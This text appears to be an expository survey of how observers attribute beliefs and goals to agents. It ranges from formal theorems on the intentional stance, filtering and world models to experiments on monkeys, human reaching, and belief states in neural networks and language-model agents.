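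McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, look only at a system's behaviour. They assume an observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do after inputs it never receives. The observer then attributes to the system an environment and a *success* signal, which may occur at any step and which the system doesn't see. The system's goal is to make success occur at least once, so a single probability replaces the standard model's discounted sum.

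The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Its main theorem about behaviour is that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment and goal of this kind exactly when the policy is deterministic.

One half of the proof concerns policies that randomise. Any such policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the weighted average of theirs. At least one of them must do at least as well as the average, so the randomised policy can't be the only best one.

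For the other half, let π be any deterministic policy, and consider a world where sensor readings are random and success occurs with probability 3/4 at every step as long as the agent does what π would do. After any other action, success never occurs again. An agent that follows π eventually succeeds with probability 1, because its chance of having failed at every step shrinks towards zero. An agent that might depart from π might do so before its first success and then never succeed. So π is the only policy that succeeds with probability 1.

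The construction works for any deterministic policy, however pointless. A broken robot that always turns left is the ideal agent for a world in which any other movement ruins its chances of success. Randomised policies can also be optimal, though other policies are then equally good, as in a world where nothing the agent does matters. Describing a system as acting as if it had some goal and some beliefs therefore gives almost no information about it. McGregor and colleagues call their result "a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by whether they behave in this way.

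This is compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which excludes some agents because it starts from preferences between outcomes that the theorist has already described. Under such a description, someone who keeps paying for the money pump's circle of swaps violates transitivity. But an observer who may choose how to describe the outcomes can say that this person values the swaps themselves. The same difficulty arose over Allais's choices.

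McGregor and colleagues agree that it would rarely be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does. Their framework has no measure of which description is better. It also can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A person might hold the first belief and need time to work out the second, so the framework leaves out a common source of delays and mistakes.

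### Acting as if success has not yet come

The framework gives more informative results about how attributed beliefs change. Suppose an agent's first step succeeds with probability 0.9. The agent enters environment X if the step succeeds and environment Y if it fails, but it can't tell X from Y and doesn't know whether the step succeeded. At the second step, action A succeeds only in X and action B succeeds only in Y.

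An ordinary Bayesian filter gives X a probability of 0.9. An agent that uses this belief to maximise its chance of future success chooses A. But A works only in cases where the agent has already succeeded, so the probability of at least one success remains 0.9. Choosing B raises that probability to 1, because B works whenever the agent has not already succeeded.

The agent should therefore act as if it had not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding update *value-laden filtering*. It conditions on the agent's action, its observation and the absence of success, even though the agent doesn't observe whether success occurred. They prove that if a policy is optimal for an attributed environment and goal, the rest of the policy after any possible history is optimal for the environment updated in this way.

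An observer can restore ordinary filtering by adding "already succeeded" to the hidden state and counting only the first success.

| Description of the second step | Attributed belief | Best action | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, any success counts | X 0.9, Y 0.1 | A | 0.9 |
| Value-laden filter | Y 1 | B | 1 |
| Ordinary filter, success recorded in the state | X and succeeded 0.9, Y and not succeeded 0.1 | B | 1 |

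In the last row, A adds nothing to the chance of a first success and B adds 0.1, so the ordinary belief now leads to the right action. The original difficulty arose because a belief about the present is enough only when the objective is a sum of rewards, and succeeding "at least once" is not. McGregor and colleagues prove that removing every success signal after the first always makes ordinary filtering correct and leaves each policy's chance of success unchanged.

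If a policy is optimal for some goal, an observer can always attribute to the agent beliefs that follow the standard Bayesian filter, even if the agent stores none. This supports the model's defenders, but the observer has to choose the hidden states to suit the goal, so the attributed beliefs depend on the attributed values.

### The absent-minded driver

This guarantee can fail when the agent has limited memory. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example in 1997. A driver is on a motorway with two identical exits. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4 and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can't remember whether it has already passed an exit, so it must use the same rule at both.

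A driver that always exits gets 0, and one that always continues gets 1. If it continues with probability p at each exit, it takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p². Its expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. So the best policy without memory randomises and does better than either fixed choice.

If we attribute beliefs to this driver, its behaviour stops fitting them once it passes the first exit. The driver starts out before the first exit, so after it continues, the filter assigns probability 1 to being at the second exit. The best action there is to leave and collect 4, but the driver again continues with probability 2/3, which yields only 2 on average.

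The observer could instead attribute to the driver the same uncertain belief about its location at both exits. The driver meets the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so three fifths of the exits it meets are first exits. If the driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at any later exit, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so randomising is acceptable. But a filter can't keep that probability at 3/5 after the driver continues, because the driver can't still be at the first exit.

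No belief about this road that one could attribute to the driver both fits its behaviour and updates in the required way. One could attribute to the driver the belief that its choices never matter, which would need no updating, but this would give no information about the exits.

McGregor and colleagues use a variant in which only the second exit counts as success. The driver then does best by turning off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time, but the same problem arises. Another of their examples shows that randomness isn't the cause. In it, a machine must give a starting response and then copy whichever of n signals it receives, but it has only n memory states, which are enough for the copying but not for the starting response as well. The best such machine is deterministic and gives the starting response to one of the signals instead of copying it.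 Once it has started, a different machine of the same size would do better, so this one no longer acts optimally on the filtered belief.

Value-laden filtering provably works for a limited class of agents if the class is *closed under splicing*. This means that if two policies are available, so is the policy that follows the first until a particular history occurs and then switches to the second. An agent with no memory can't make such a switch. The result makes it harder to combine bounded optimality with as-if beliefs, because the best program for a small machine may not behave like a filter for the problem it solves.

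### What a thermostat can believe

The "good regulator" theorem that Keramati and Gutkin cited was published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970. It states that a good regulator must be a model of its system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Their own theorem covers every deterministic agent that regulates successfully, but it uses a weaker notion of a model.

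An observer first chooses a *good set* G, which contains the combinations of agent state x and environment state y that count as success. These may concern a room's temperature or the agent's own body. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The attributed belief in state x is then

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

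This belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. When the agent acts and observes, it may rule out some possibilities and forget information it no longer needs.

For example, suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when its heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step when the heater is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 22 degrees and on again at 19. The room then stays between 19 and 22. R pairs "on" with temperatures of 19, 20 and 21, and "off" with 20, 21 and 22. So an observer can say that the thermostat believes the temperature is between 19 and 21 whenever the heater is on.

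After one step of heating from that belief, the temperature must be 20, 21 or 22. If the thermostat detects that the temperature has not reached 22, only 20 and 21 remain. The heater stays on, so the attributed belief is again "19 to 21". This includes both remaining possibilities but also 19, a loss of precision that the theorem allows.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator, for a given G and R, exactly when it has consistent beliefs of this kind that always imply its goal is met. The proof mostly restates the definition of R. The attributed beliefs update consistently if and only if the agent and environment never leave R. The result extends *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), which connected interpretation maps to control theory but assumed that the controller could observe the whole system.

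Some of the models the theorem attributes to systems are trivial. A doorstop has one state and keeps a door open by being there. The belief attributed to it is the whole of R and never changes, so it has a "model" but learns nothing. The theorem also applies to a detective whose model changes with the evidence as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how far a system is from the trivial case.

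The new theorem somewhat weakens a common argument against the standard model. Researchers who take an embodied approach have built many robots that succeed with no apparent model of their surroundings, but these robots are not counterexamples to the theorem. Nor is the theorem a reason for an engineer to build a model into a robot. The observer chooses which part of the world is the agent, what the agent is trying to do and which R explains its success. Enactivists would base some of these choices on survival, for example by taking G to be the states in which the organism still exists. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems, and extending it to systems that involve chance is not straightforward.

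### Recovering a model of the actual world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result by assuming more about the agent. If an agent can pursue many goals in one environment, anyone who has its policy can use it to work out the environment's true transition probabilities.

Suppose we want to know how often a lift comes promptly when the delivery robot calls it. We can find out without watching the lift or looking inside the robot, by offering the robot a choice between two goals. The first is met if the lift comes promptly more than 60 times in the next 100 calls, and the second if it comes promptly at most 60 times. If the goals require different first actions, the robot's first action shows which goal it thinks it is more likely to achieve. We then repeat the choice with other thresholds. If the lift comes promptly 70% of the time,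 a perfect robot's choice will switch at a threshold of about 70.

The theorem covers agents that are less than perfect. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and suppose its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

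For the lift, with P = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the robot is perfect and 0.092 if it is only half as successful as a perfect one. The bound is less useful for rare events. With P = 0.001 and a perfect robot, the error can be as large as 0.0045, which is more than four times the probability. A capable agent may therefore know little about unlikely transitions, including dangerous ones.

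Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences, at roughly the rate the theorem predicts.

The determinism theorem let the observer invent both a goal and an environment, while here the environment is real and the agent must succeed at many different goals in it. A robot that always turns left would fail at most of them. Savage's theorem also lacks this connection to the real world, because it derives beliefs from preferences whether or not the beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a purely random policy.

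They also show that an agent needs to know transition probabilities when its goals extend beyond the next step. If all its goals concern the next step, it can be optimal for every one of them, however many there are, even though its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

The result supports less of the standard model than its title may suggest. It assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite world whose probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. It doesn't cover Bayesian filtering, which is needed only when part of the state is hidden, or show that the agent uses the recovered probabilities to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. The policy here does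 contain the information, but an outsider may need many carefully chosen questions to extract it.

These questions are hard to put to organisms. We can give the robot any goal, but we cannot ask a bacterium to choose between two bets about sugar.

### Telling agents from devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a description by goals is better than a mechanical one, and not just whether it is possible. Their observer considers a set of possible agents and a set of possible *devices*, which follow a direct rule from inputs to outputs. Each set starts with a probability of one half. If M_g is the average probability that the agents give to the observed behaviour, and M_d the average that the devices give to it, then by Bayes' rule

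P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when it's cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near this temperature". The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and a mechanical description needs a huge list of numbers.

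The paper's own tests use a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes takes a wrong step. Each possible device chooses its next move based on its last move and what is directly in front of it. There are 24 combinations of last move and what is in front, which allow about 280 trillion fixed rules for choosing the next move.

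Suppose the triangle takes eight steps. Each is the only best step towards the red balloon, and each is taken in a combination the triangle has not met before. Averaged over all possible error rates, the red-seeking agent gives this path a probability of 1/9. Because there are four possible goals, M_g is at least 1/36. Because the combinations are new, the devices give each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at every step, so M_d is 1/65,536. The observer is then more than 99.9% sure that the triangle is an agent. If the triangle instead keeps following the wall around the room, the same combinations recur with the same moves, and the device explanation soon becomes the more probable one.

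McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate agents from other systems in this way, since every deterministic device is ideal for some goal. The two results are compatible, though, because an observer can penalise complicated goals, and a goal that amounts to "do exactly what this rule does" is at least as complicated as the rule. The test therefore overcomes the objection that such descriptions are always available, but its result depends on what the observer counts as simple, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative.

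The observer's computing power matters too. With a Solomonoff prior, the device set includes a program that takes a goal and calculates what an agent with that goal would do. Describing the agent as a device then requires no more extra bits than the length of this program, however long the observer watches. If the prior also penalises computing time, the agent description can keep a larger advantage.

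### Which part of an imperfect agent is at fault

An observer with good reason to call something an agent may still be unable to tell which of its parts is which. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz has pointed out that there are rival ways to divide an imperfect agent into parts. The choice between divisions may not matter much when an agent acts ideally, since it counts as rational under all of them, but when it makes mistakes, which part is at fault depends on the division.

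In the tiger problem, suppose an agent that does not discount hears correctly with probability 0.85 but opens a door only after hearing the tiger four more times on one side than the other. With the usual rewards, it should open at a lead of three. Perhaps it values the outcomes correctly and plans perfectly, but believes that it hears correctly only 75% of the time. Or perhaps it knows how well it hears, but assigns the tiger a penalty of 500 instead of 100. A lead of four is optimal in either case. The agent might also have the right beliefs and values, but follow a planning rule under which it always waits for one sound too many.

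These agents behave identically in this problem, but evidence about how well the first agent hears would change its behaviour and not the others'. An observer who sees only the original problem cannot choose between the three descriptions. An experimenter has a better chance of telling them apart by changing the rewards, giving the agent new information or examining its internal states.

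## What animals, people and trained networks do

Experimenters have tested animals, people and trained networks by changing their rewards, giving them new information and examining their internal states. The results show how closely the workings of successful agents match the standard model. They do not settle whether the model is the right ideal, since an agent can fall short of a correct standard.

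### Patient and impatient monkeys

Animals seem extremely impatient when they choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. According to *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, a delay of one to five seconds typically halves the value of a reward in species from guppies to apes.

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, tested four rhesus monkeys on a choice of this kind and on a foraging game, in alternating blocks on the same days. In the choice task, two bars on a screen stood for two drinks. A bar's colour showed the size of the drink, and its height showed the delay, which was at most six seconds. A blank period after the drink made every trial equally long, so a monkey got the most to drink by always choosing the larger one. The monkeys often took the smaller, sooner drink. Blanchard and Hayden fitted the monkeys'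 choices with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay, and found values of k between 0.38 and 0.77 per second. A drink therefore lost between 28% and 43% of its value in the first second.

In the foraging game, a monkey could stay at a "patch" and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was about 22 microlitres smaller than the one before, starting from 333. Or it could leave, wait several seconds for nothing and start on a fresh patch. Suppose leaving takes 8 seconds. With a pause of one second after each choice, and ignoring reaction times, a monkey that leaves after n drinks gets

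(344n − 11n²) / (1.6n + 9)

microlitres per second. This is highest at nine drinks. A steep discounter would stay longer, because the drinks at the next patch are so far away.

The monkeys left patches at close to the best time. With accidental early departures removed, their behaviour differed from the rate-maximising rule by 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations on Blanchard and Hayden's index, and from the predictions of their own discount curves by 0.67 to 1.07. Monkeys were no more likely to overstay at a patch on days when they were unusually impatient in the choice task.

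Blanchard and Hayden suspect that monkeys do not understand the blank period after the drink. This could produce a hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose a monkey picks the option with more drink per second, but counts only the delay D and a fixed c further seconds of each trial. It then ranks a drink of size r by r/(D + c), which gives the same ranking as r/(1 + D/c), the hyperbolic discount formula with k = 1/c. If monkeys choose this way, the measured values of k imply that they count between 1.3 and 2.6 seconds besides the delay. The true figure varies with the delay and is usually larger.

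The study favours average reward over discounting as a description of these animals, at least over several seconds. It involved only four monkeys, and the two tasks differ in more than one way, so it can't establish which feature made the monkeys patient. But related results support the same conclusion, and none of these tasks shows that animals have a single discount factor. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) found in two experiments that people also made choices closer to optimal when the options resembled foraging. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, chimpanzees waited one minute for a larger reward on 64% of trials and two minutes on 55%. The monkeys in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* preferred sequences of increasing rewards, although any discounter with γ below 1 would want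 the largest reward first.

### A patient agent that looks impatient

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) offers an explanation that doesn't require discounting. Its agent cares equally about all times and updates by Bayes' rule, but it has to imagine future rewards, and does so less accurately the further away they are. The paper cites Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys as discounting by 10% per second, far less than the fitted curves imply.

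Let u be the true utility of an event t steps away. The agent's mental simulation gives it a signal s, which equals u plus random error with variance σₑ²t. Before simulating, the agent knows only that events of this kind have a mean utility μ and a variance σᵤ². Bayes' rule then gives the estimate

μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σₑ²/σᵤ²

The noisier the signal, the more the agent relies on the mean, μ. If μ is zero, the agent's average estimate of an event's utility is the true utility multiplied by D(t), so the agent appears to discount hyperbolically.

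With α = 1, the agent's average estimates reproduce the preference reversal between a reward of 70 on day 7 and one of 80 on day 8. Unlike Sozou's agent, which was unsure of its risk of death, this one changes its mind. But it would not choose to bind itself in advance, because it expects to judge better when the reward is closer.

Their example of a driver shows how the mistake can seem reasonable to someone who cares about the future. Hitting a certain pothole will cost 4, and steering round it now would cost 2. Most potholes are small, with a mean cost of 1 and a variance of 1, and the view from a distance adds noise with a variance of 9. The driver therefore gives the view a weight of only 1/10, and the average estimate of the damage is 1 + (4 − 1)/10, or 1.3. This is less than the cost of steering round the pothole, so the driver keeps going.

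The theory can explain why the same monkey is patient in one task and impatient in another, since its foresight may be better in a familiar kind of problem. Unlike ordinary discounting, the theory also predicts that people will look more patient when they have more experience or more time to think, and that a good event that is worse than average for its kind will look better the further away it is.

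The main weakness is that the noise can be chosen freely. Any curve D(t) that falls from 1 towards zero fits if the variance of the noise at delay t is σᵤ²(1/D(t) − 1), so a good fit means little unless someone measures the noise independently. Exponential discounting, for instance, requires the noise variance to grow exponentially. For γ = 0.9, it must be about 190 times σᵤ² after 50 steps and over 37,000 times after 100. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions behind this case "heroic". So their theory supports Bayesian belief and expected utility, but it removes the discount factor from the agent's preferences and gives little reason to expect exponential discounting in behaviour.

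### Reaching and aiming

In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested the correction step of Bayesian filtering. People reached for a target without seeing their hand, guided by a cursor the experimenters shifted sideways. The shift varied from trial to trial, with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the movement, the cursor appeared briefly as a sharp dot or a blurred cloud, or did not appear at all.

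If the view has an error with standard deviation σ, the Bayesian estimate of the shift in centimetres is

w × (shift seen) + (1 − w) × 1, where w = 0.25/(0.25 + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, for example, someone who sees a shift of 2 cm should assume 1.5 cm. People's corrections followed this pattern, relying more on the average shift when the cursor was blurrier. They saw where they ended up only on trials with a sharp cursor, so they can't simply have learned a separate correction for each level of blur by trial and error.

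This is good evidence for the standard model's account of belief, in a setting that suits it. One hidden quantity varied according to a fixed bell curve, and people had about a thousand trials to learn the curve. Körding and Wolpert also estimated σ from the same responses they were trying to explain, so the experiment tests the pattern of the weights better than their exact size.

Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy added payoffs. They had people quickly touch a target on a screen, where a penalty area overlapped it. People don't touch exactly where they aim, so the best aim point is shifted away from the penalty area by a distance that depends on how much their touches scatter. The experimenters measured each person's scatter and calculated the best aim point. Where people touched closely matched it, according to the review *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor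 for falls in aging*.

Later studies often found worse performance. Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, asked 21 people to make quick reaching movements towards a line 30 cm away. The score rose to 100 at the line and dropped to zero beyond it. Some people consistently aimed too close to the line and others too far from it, and they still did so a few days later. Eleven of them then saw a display of the scatter in their own reaches after every 50 trials. They missed the best aim point by 0.39 cm on average, compared with 0.30 cm for those without the display. People also chose poor aim points when they only had to place a picture of the scatter on the screen. Lack of information about their own movements therefore can't be the main cause of their poor aim.

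However, such errors can have very little effect on the score. If the score rises in proportion to distance and a person's endpoints have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the best aim point is about 2.2 cm short of the line and earns 91.3 points on average. Aiming 0.3 cm closer to the line earns 90.9. A learner would need a great many trials to notice the difference, so mistakes of this size are weak evidence of how people aim when more is at stake.

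Researchers have often contrasted people's good aiming with their well-known mistakes in written gambles, such as Allais's. The contrast is weaker when the written and movement tasks offer equivalent gambles. In 2009, Shih-Wei Wu, Mauricio Delgado and Maloney had the same people choose between written lotteries and between equivalent lotteries in which the chance of winning depended on hitting a target. People overweighted small probabilities in the written lotteries but underweighted them in the movement lotteries, where they also took more risks. They therefore departed from expected utility in both formats. People may estimate the scatter of their own movements well, but that alone does not make them maximise expected gain.

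### Catching a ball and changing one's mind

The studies of reaching fit the idea of an agent that estimates first and then acts, but ball-catching fits it less well. In experiments that Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes published in the 1990s, skilled fielders reached the landing point at the same moment as the ball, running so that the tangent of their gaze angle rose at a nearly steady rate, as Chapman's rule requires. If they had known where the ball would land, they could have run there and waited.

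Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren devised a stricter test in 2009. They used virtual reality to change the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, so that Chapman's rule and a prediction based on normal flight would lead the catcher to different places. People moved as Chapman's rule predicted. The result favours the embodied account of catching, though only for a ball that stays in view.

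The known rules for catching a ball may be what the standard model prescribes in ordinary conditions, whether or not fielders perform its calculations, so their use of these rules does not show that the model's prescriptions are bad. In 2016, Boris Belousov and colleagues treated catching as a POMDP with continuous time and space, and calculated good policies for different amounts of noise and delay. When the simulated catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball, its movements followed the known rules. When its reactions were slow compared with the ball's flight, it had to run to a predicted landing point.

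Paul Cisek, Giovanni Pezzulo and others think that laboratory tasks hide a further difficulty. A typical experiment presents fixed options, waits for a decision and treats the movement as a report of it, whereas a lion chasing gazelles has to choose between options that change as it runs. In 2005, Cisek and John Kalaska recorded from a brain area that prepares movements while monkeys waited to learn which of two targets to reach for. Cells there signalled both possible reaches at once until a cue identified the correct target, and then signalled only that reach. The brain seems to prepare several actions before choosing between them.

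A movement already under way can also affect the choice. In a 2014 experiment by Diana Burk, Wolpert and colleagues, people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting and reached for one of two targets. They sometimes changed course in mid-reach, because their brains were still processing what they had seen before they moved. They changed course less often when the targets were further apart and switching took more effort. In 2015, Nathan Lepora and Pezzulo compared models of such choices and found that models in which the movement feeds back into the decision explained the paths of people's hands better than models in which the decision is complete before the movement starts.

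These results count against a strict division between deciding and acting, but the standard model does not need one. Suppose the correct target is worth 10, and a hand already moving left needs 1 more unit of effort to reach the left target and 4 to reach the right one. If p is the probability that the right-hand target is correct, switching is better when 10p − 4 exceeds 10(1 − p) − 1, which requires p above 0.65. Before the hand moved, when both targets took equal effort, the threshold was 0.5. An expected-utility agent should therefore show this growing commitment once the position of its hand is part of the state. *A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control* (Rigoux and Guigon, 2012) derives both choices and the details of movements from one quantity, the discounted difference between expected reward and effort.

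### Networks that learn to act like Bayesians

Experimenters have to guess the starting beliefs of animals and people, but they can set an artificial network's training tasks and read all its internal values.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with a memory on 14 families of small problems. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, for discounted reward. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had a new bias or new payouts. Training favoured policies that did best on average over a fixed distribution of problems, without Bayes' rule being programmed in. The best possible policy by that measure is the one an ideal Bayesian would follow if its starting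 beliefs matched that distribution.

After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost identical to those of the ideal Bayesian agent. Mikulik and colleagues then found a good translation from the networks' internal states to the agent's belief states. Translating in the opposite direction worked less well. The agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but a network may be in different states after the two sequences.

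In the same paper's slot-machine problems, the states of *untrained* networks already matched the Bayesian's states fairly well, probably because a large random network preserves a trace of everything it receives. Finding the right information in a network therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it, a warning that applies to every later study that reads beliefs out of a network. The networks were also trained and tested on the same kind of problem, and only on problems with a known exact solution.

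Training does not always lead to the standard model either. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and obtained agents that were sensitive to risk or acted differently when they lacked knowledge, as people do when choosing between Ellsberg's urns. The Bayesian, expected-utility behaviour came from training for the best average score.

### Belief states inside transformers

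In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a process with three hidden states. For each sequence, they calculated an ideal observer's belief state, which is the probability it would assign to each hidden state. These three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. A linear formula fitted to estimate the belief states from the network's 64 internal values recovered nearly the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the fractal disappeared.

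Another process had 36 possible belief states, some of which imply the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only about later ones. The network represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This matters because a belief state is supposed to summarise everything relevant to the future. But the processes had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes Bayesian updates.

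Newer work addresses parts of that gap. A transformer in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) matched the exact filter's uncertainty about a hidden process to within 0.0001 bits on sequences up to the training length. Another version of about the same size, used to compare designs, was off by 0.049 bits, so the match depends on the details. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a very simple memory can reproduce the belief state exactly if the hidden state changes without randomness. The filter then only has to add log-likelihoods, as the tiger counter does.

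In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on a world with five hidden parts, each described by three numbers. A full joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 independent numbers, while separate beliefs about each part need only 5 × 2 = 10. When the parts were independent given the observations, separate beliefs were enough, and the network used about ten dimensions. When the parts were linked, the network still represented them separately at first, which lost some accuracy, and it used more dimensions only after further training. This looks more like the resource-saving approximations of bounded optimality than like the exact filter, although the network had enough capacity to represent the full joint belief.

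Ordinary language is much harder to study, because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. A language model wrote normal-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens (words or parts of words), always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new network trained on this text tracked the active direction. A linear readout of the network's internal values identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the text had been made. The readout matched that observer's full belief state with an R² of 0.49.

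However, a control network reached 0.41 on the same text, although it was trained on text in which the direction jumped at random to any of the others. Most of the readout therefore reflects recognising the current direction from its effects on the text. Only the remaining 0.08 depends on knowing how the hidden state moves, which is the knowledge a filter uses in its prediction step. Before the first change of direction in each text, when that knowledge is useless, the two networks did equally well, as expected if this explanation is right.

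In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve to Llama 3.2, a language model already trained on ordinary data. After about 100 numbers, its predictions matched the curve. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean followed quickly, while the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An agent unsure whether the world had changed would also widen the spread of its predictions. The study covers only numbers, so it is unknown whether the model treats less tidy evidence the same way.

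### Beliefs that predict answers, and beliefs that get stuck

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether as-if beliefs predict what language models do, without looking inside the models. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social-science experiment came out. For each case, a model answered 16 different prompts, giving a probability for some and a decision or a bet at stated odds for others. They then inferred a single number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

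For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and they remained accurate for new ways of framing a decision. Weaker models were much less predictable. This result is more informative than the theorem that every deterministic policy is ideal for some goal, because Smolin and Wilder required the chance of each decision to rise or fall steadily with the belief, and many patterns of answers would have failed that requirement. However, the test measures consistency, so a model with confident and completely false beliefs could pass it. The questions also concerned fixed facts, so the models didn't need to act and update their beliefs.

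Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied language models carrying out household tasks in a simulated world described in text. An agent looking for a knife might read that there was a knife on the table in front of it and then search somewhere else. They collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored something it had just observed, and asked it yes-or-no questions about the relevant fact at three moments. Before acting, the agent leaned only slightly either way. After acting but before reading the result, it leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. After reading the result, it still leaned the wrong way, but less strongly. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*.

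In terms of the filter, the agent makes a prediction and then hardly corrects it. Suppose it is 95% sure that there is no knife, and reads a description that is 99 times as likely if there is a knife as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, its probability for a knife should rise from 5% to about 84%. The simulated world's descriptions are more reliable than that, so the agents should have abandoned their mistaken beliefs after reading them.

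The cases came from episodes in which the agent had already ignored an observation, so the persistence of the wrong belief partly reflects how the cases were selected. They can't show how strongly these agents respond to observations in general, but Wang and colleagues report that this kind of neglect was the main type of failure in unsuccessful attempts. Agents succeeded more often in the same cases when they were told the true state of the world. This suggests that they could plan well enough once their beliefs were right, although the statement may also have helped by repeating what mattered.

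As a remedy, Wang and colleagues have the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it observes, and state a revised belief. With this routine, a small model trained by reinforcement learning completed 79.1% of unfamiliar household tasks, up from 70.8%. A much larger model that was only prompted to follow the routine improved from 47.6% to 49.8%. The routine has the same predict-and-correct structure as Bayesian filtering, but its beliefs are sentences without probabilities. The gains support the defenders' claim that keeping an explicit, updated belief state helps an agent act well, but they do not show that the belief state has to be a probability distribution.
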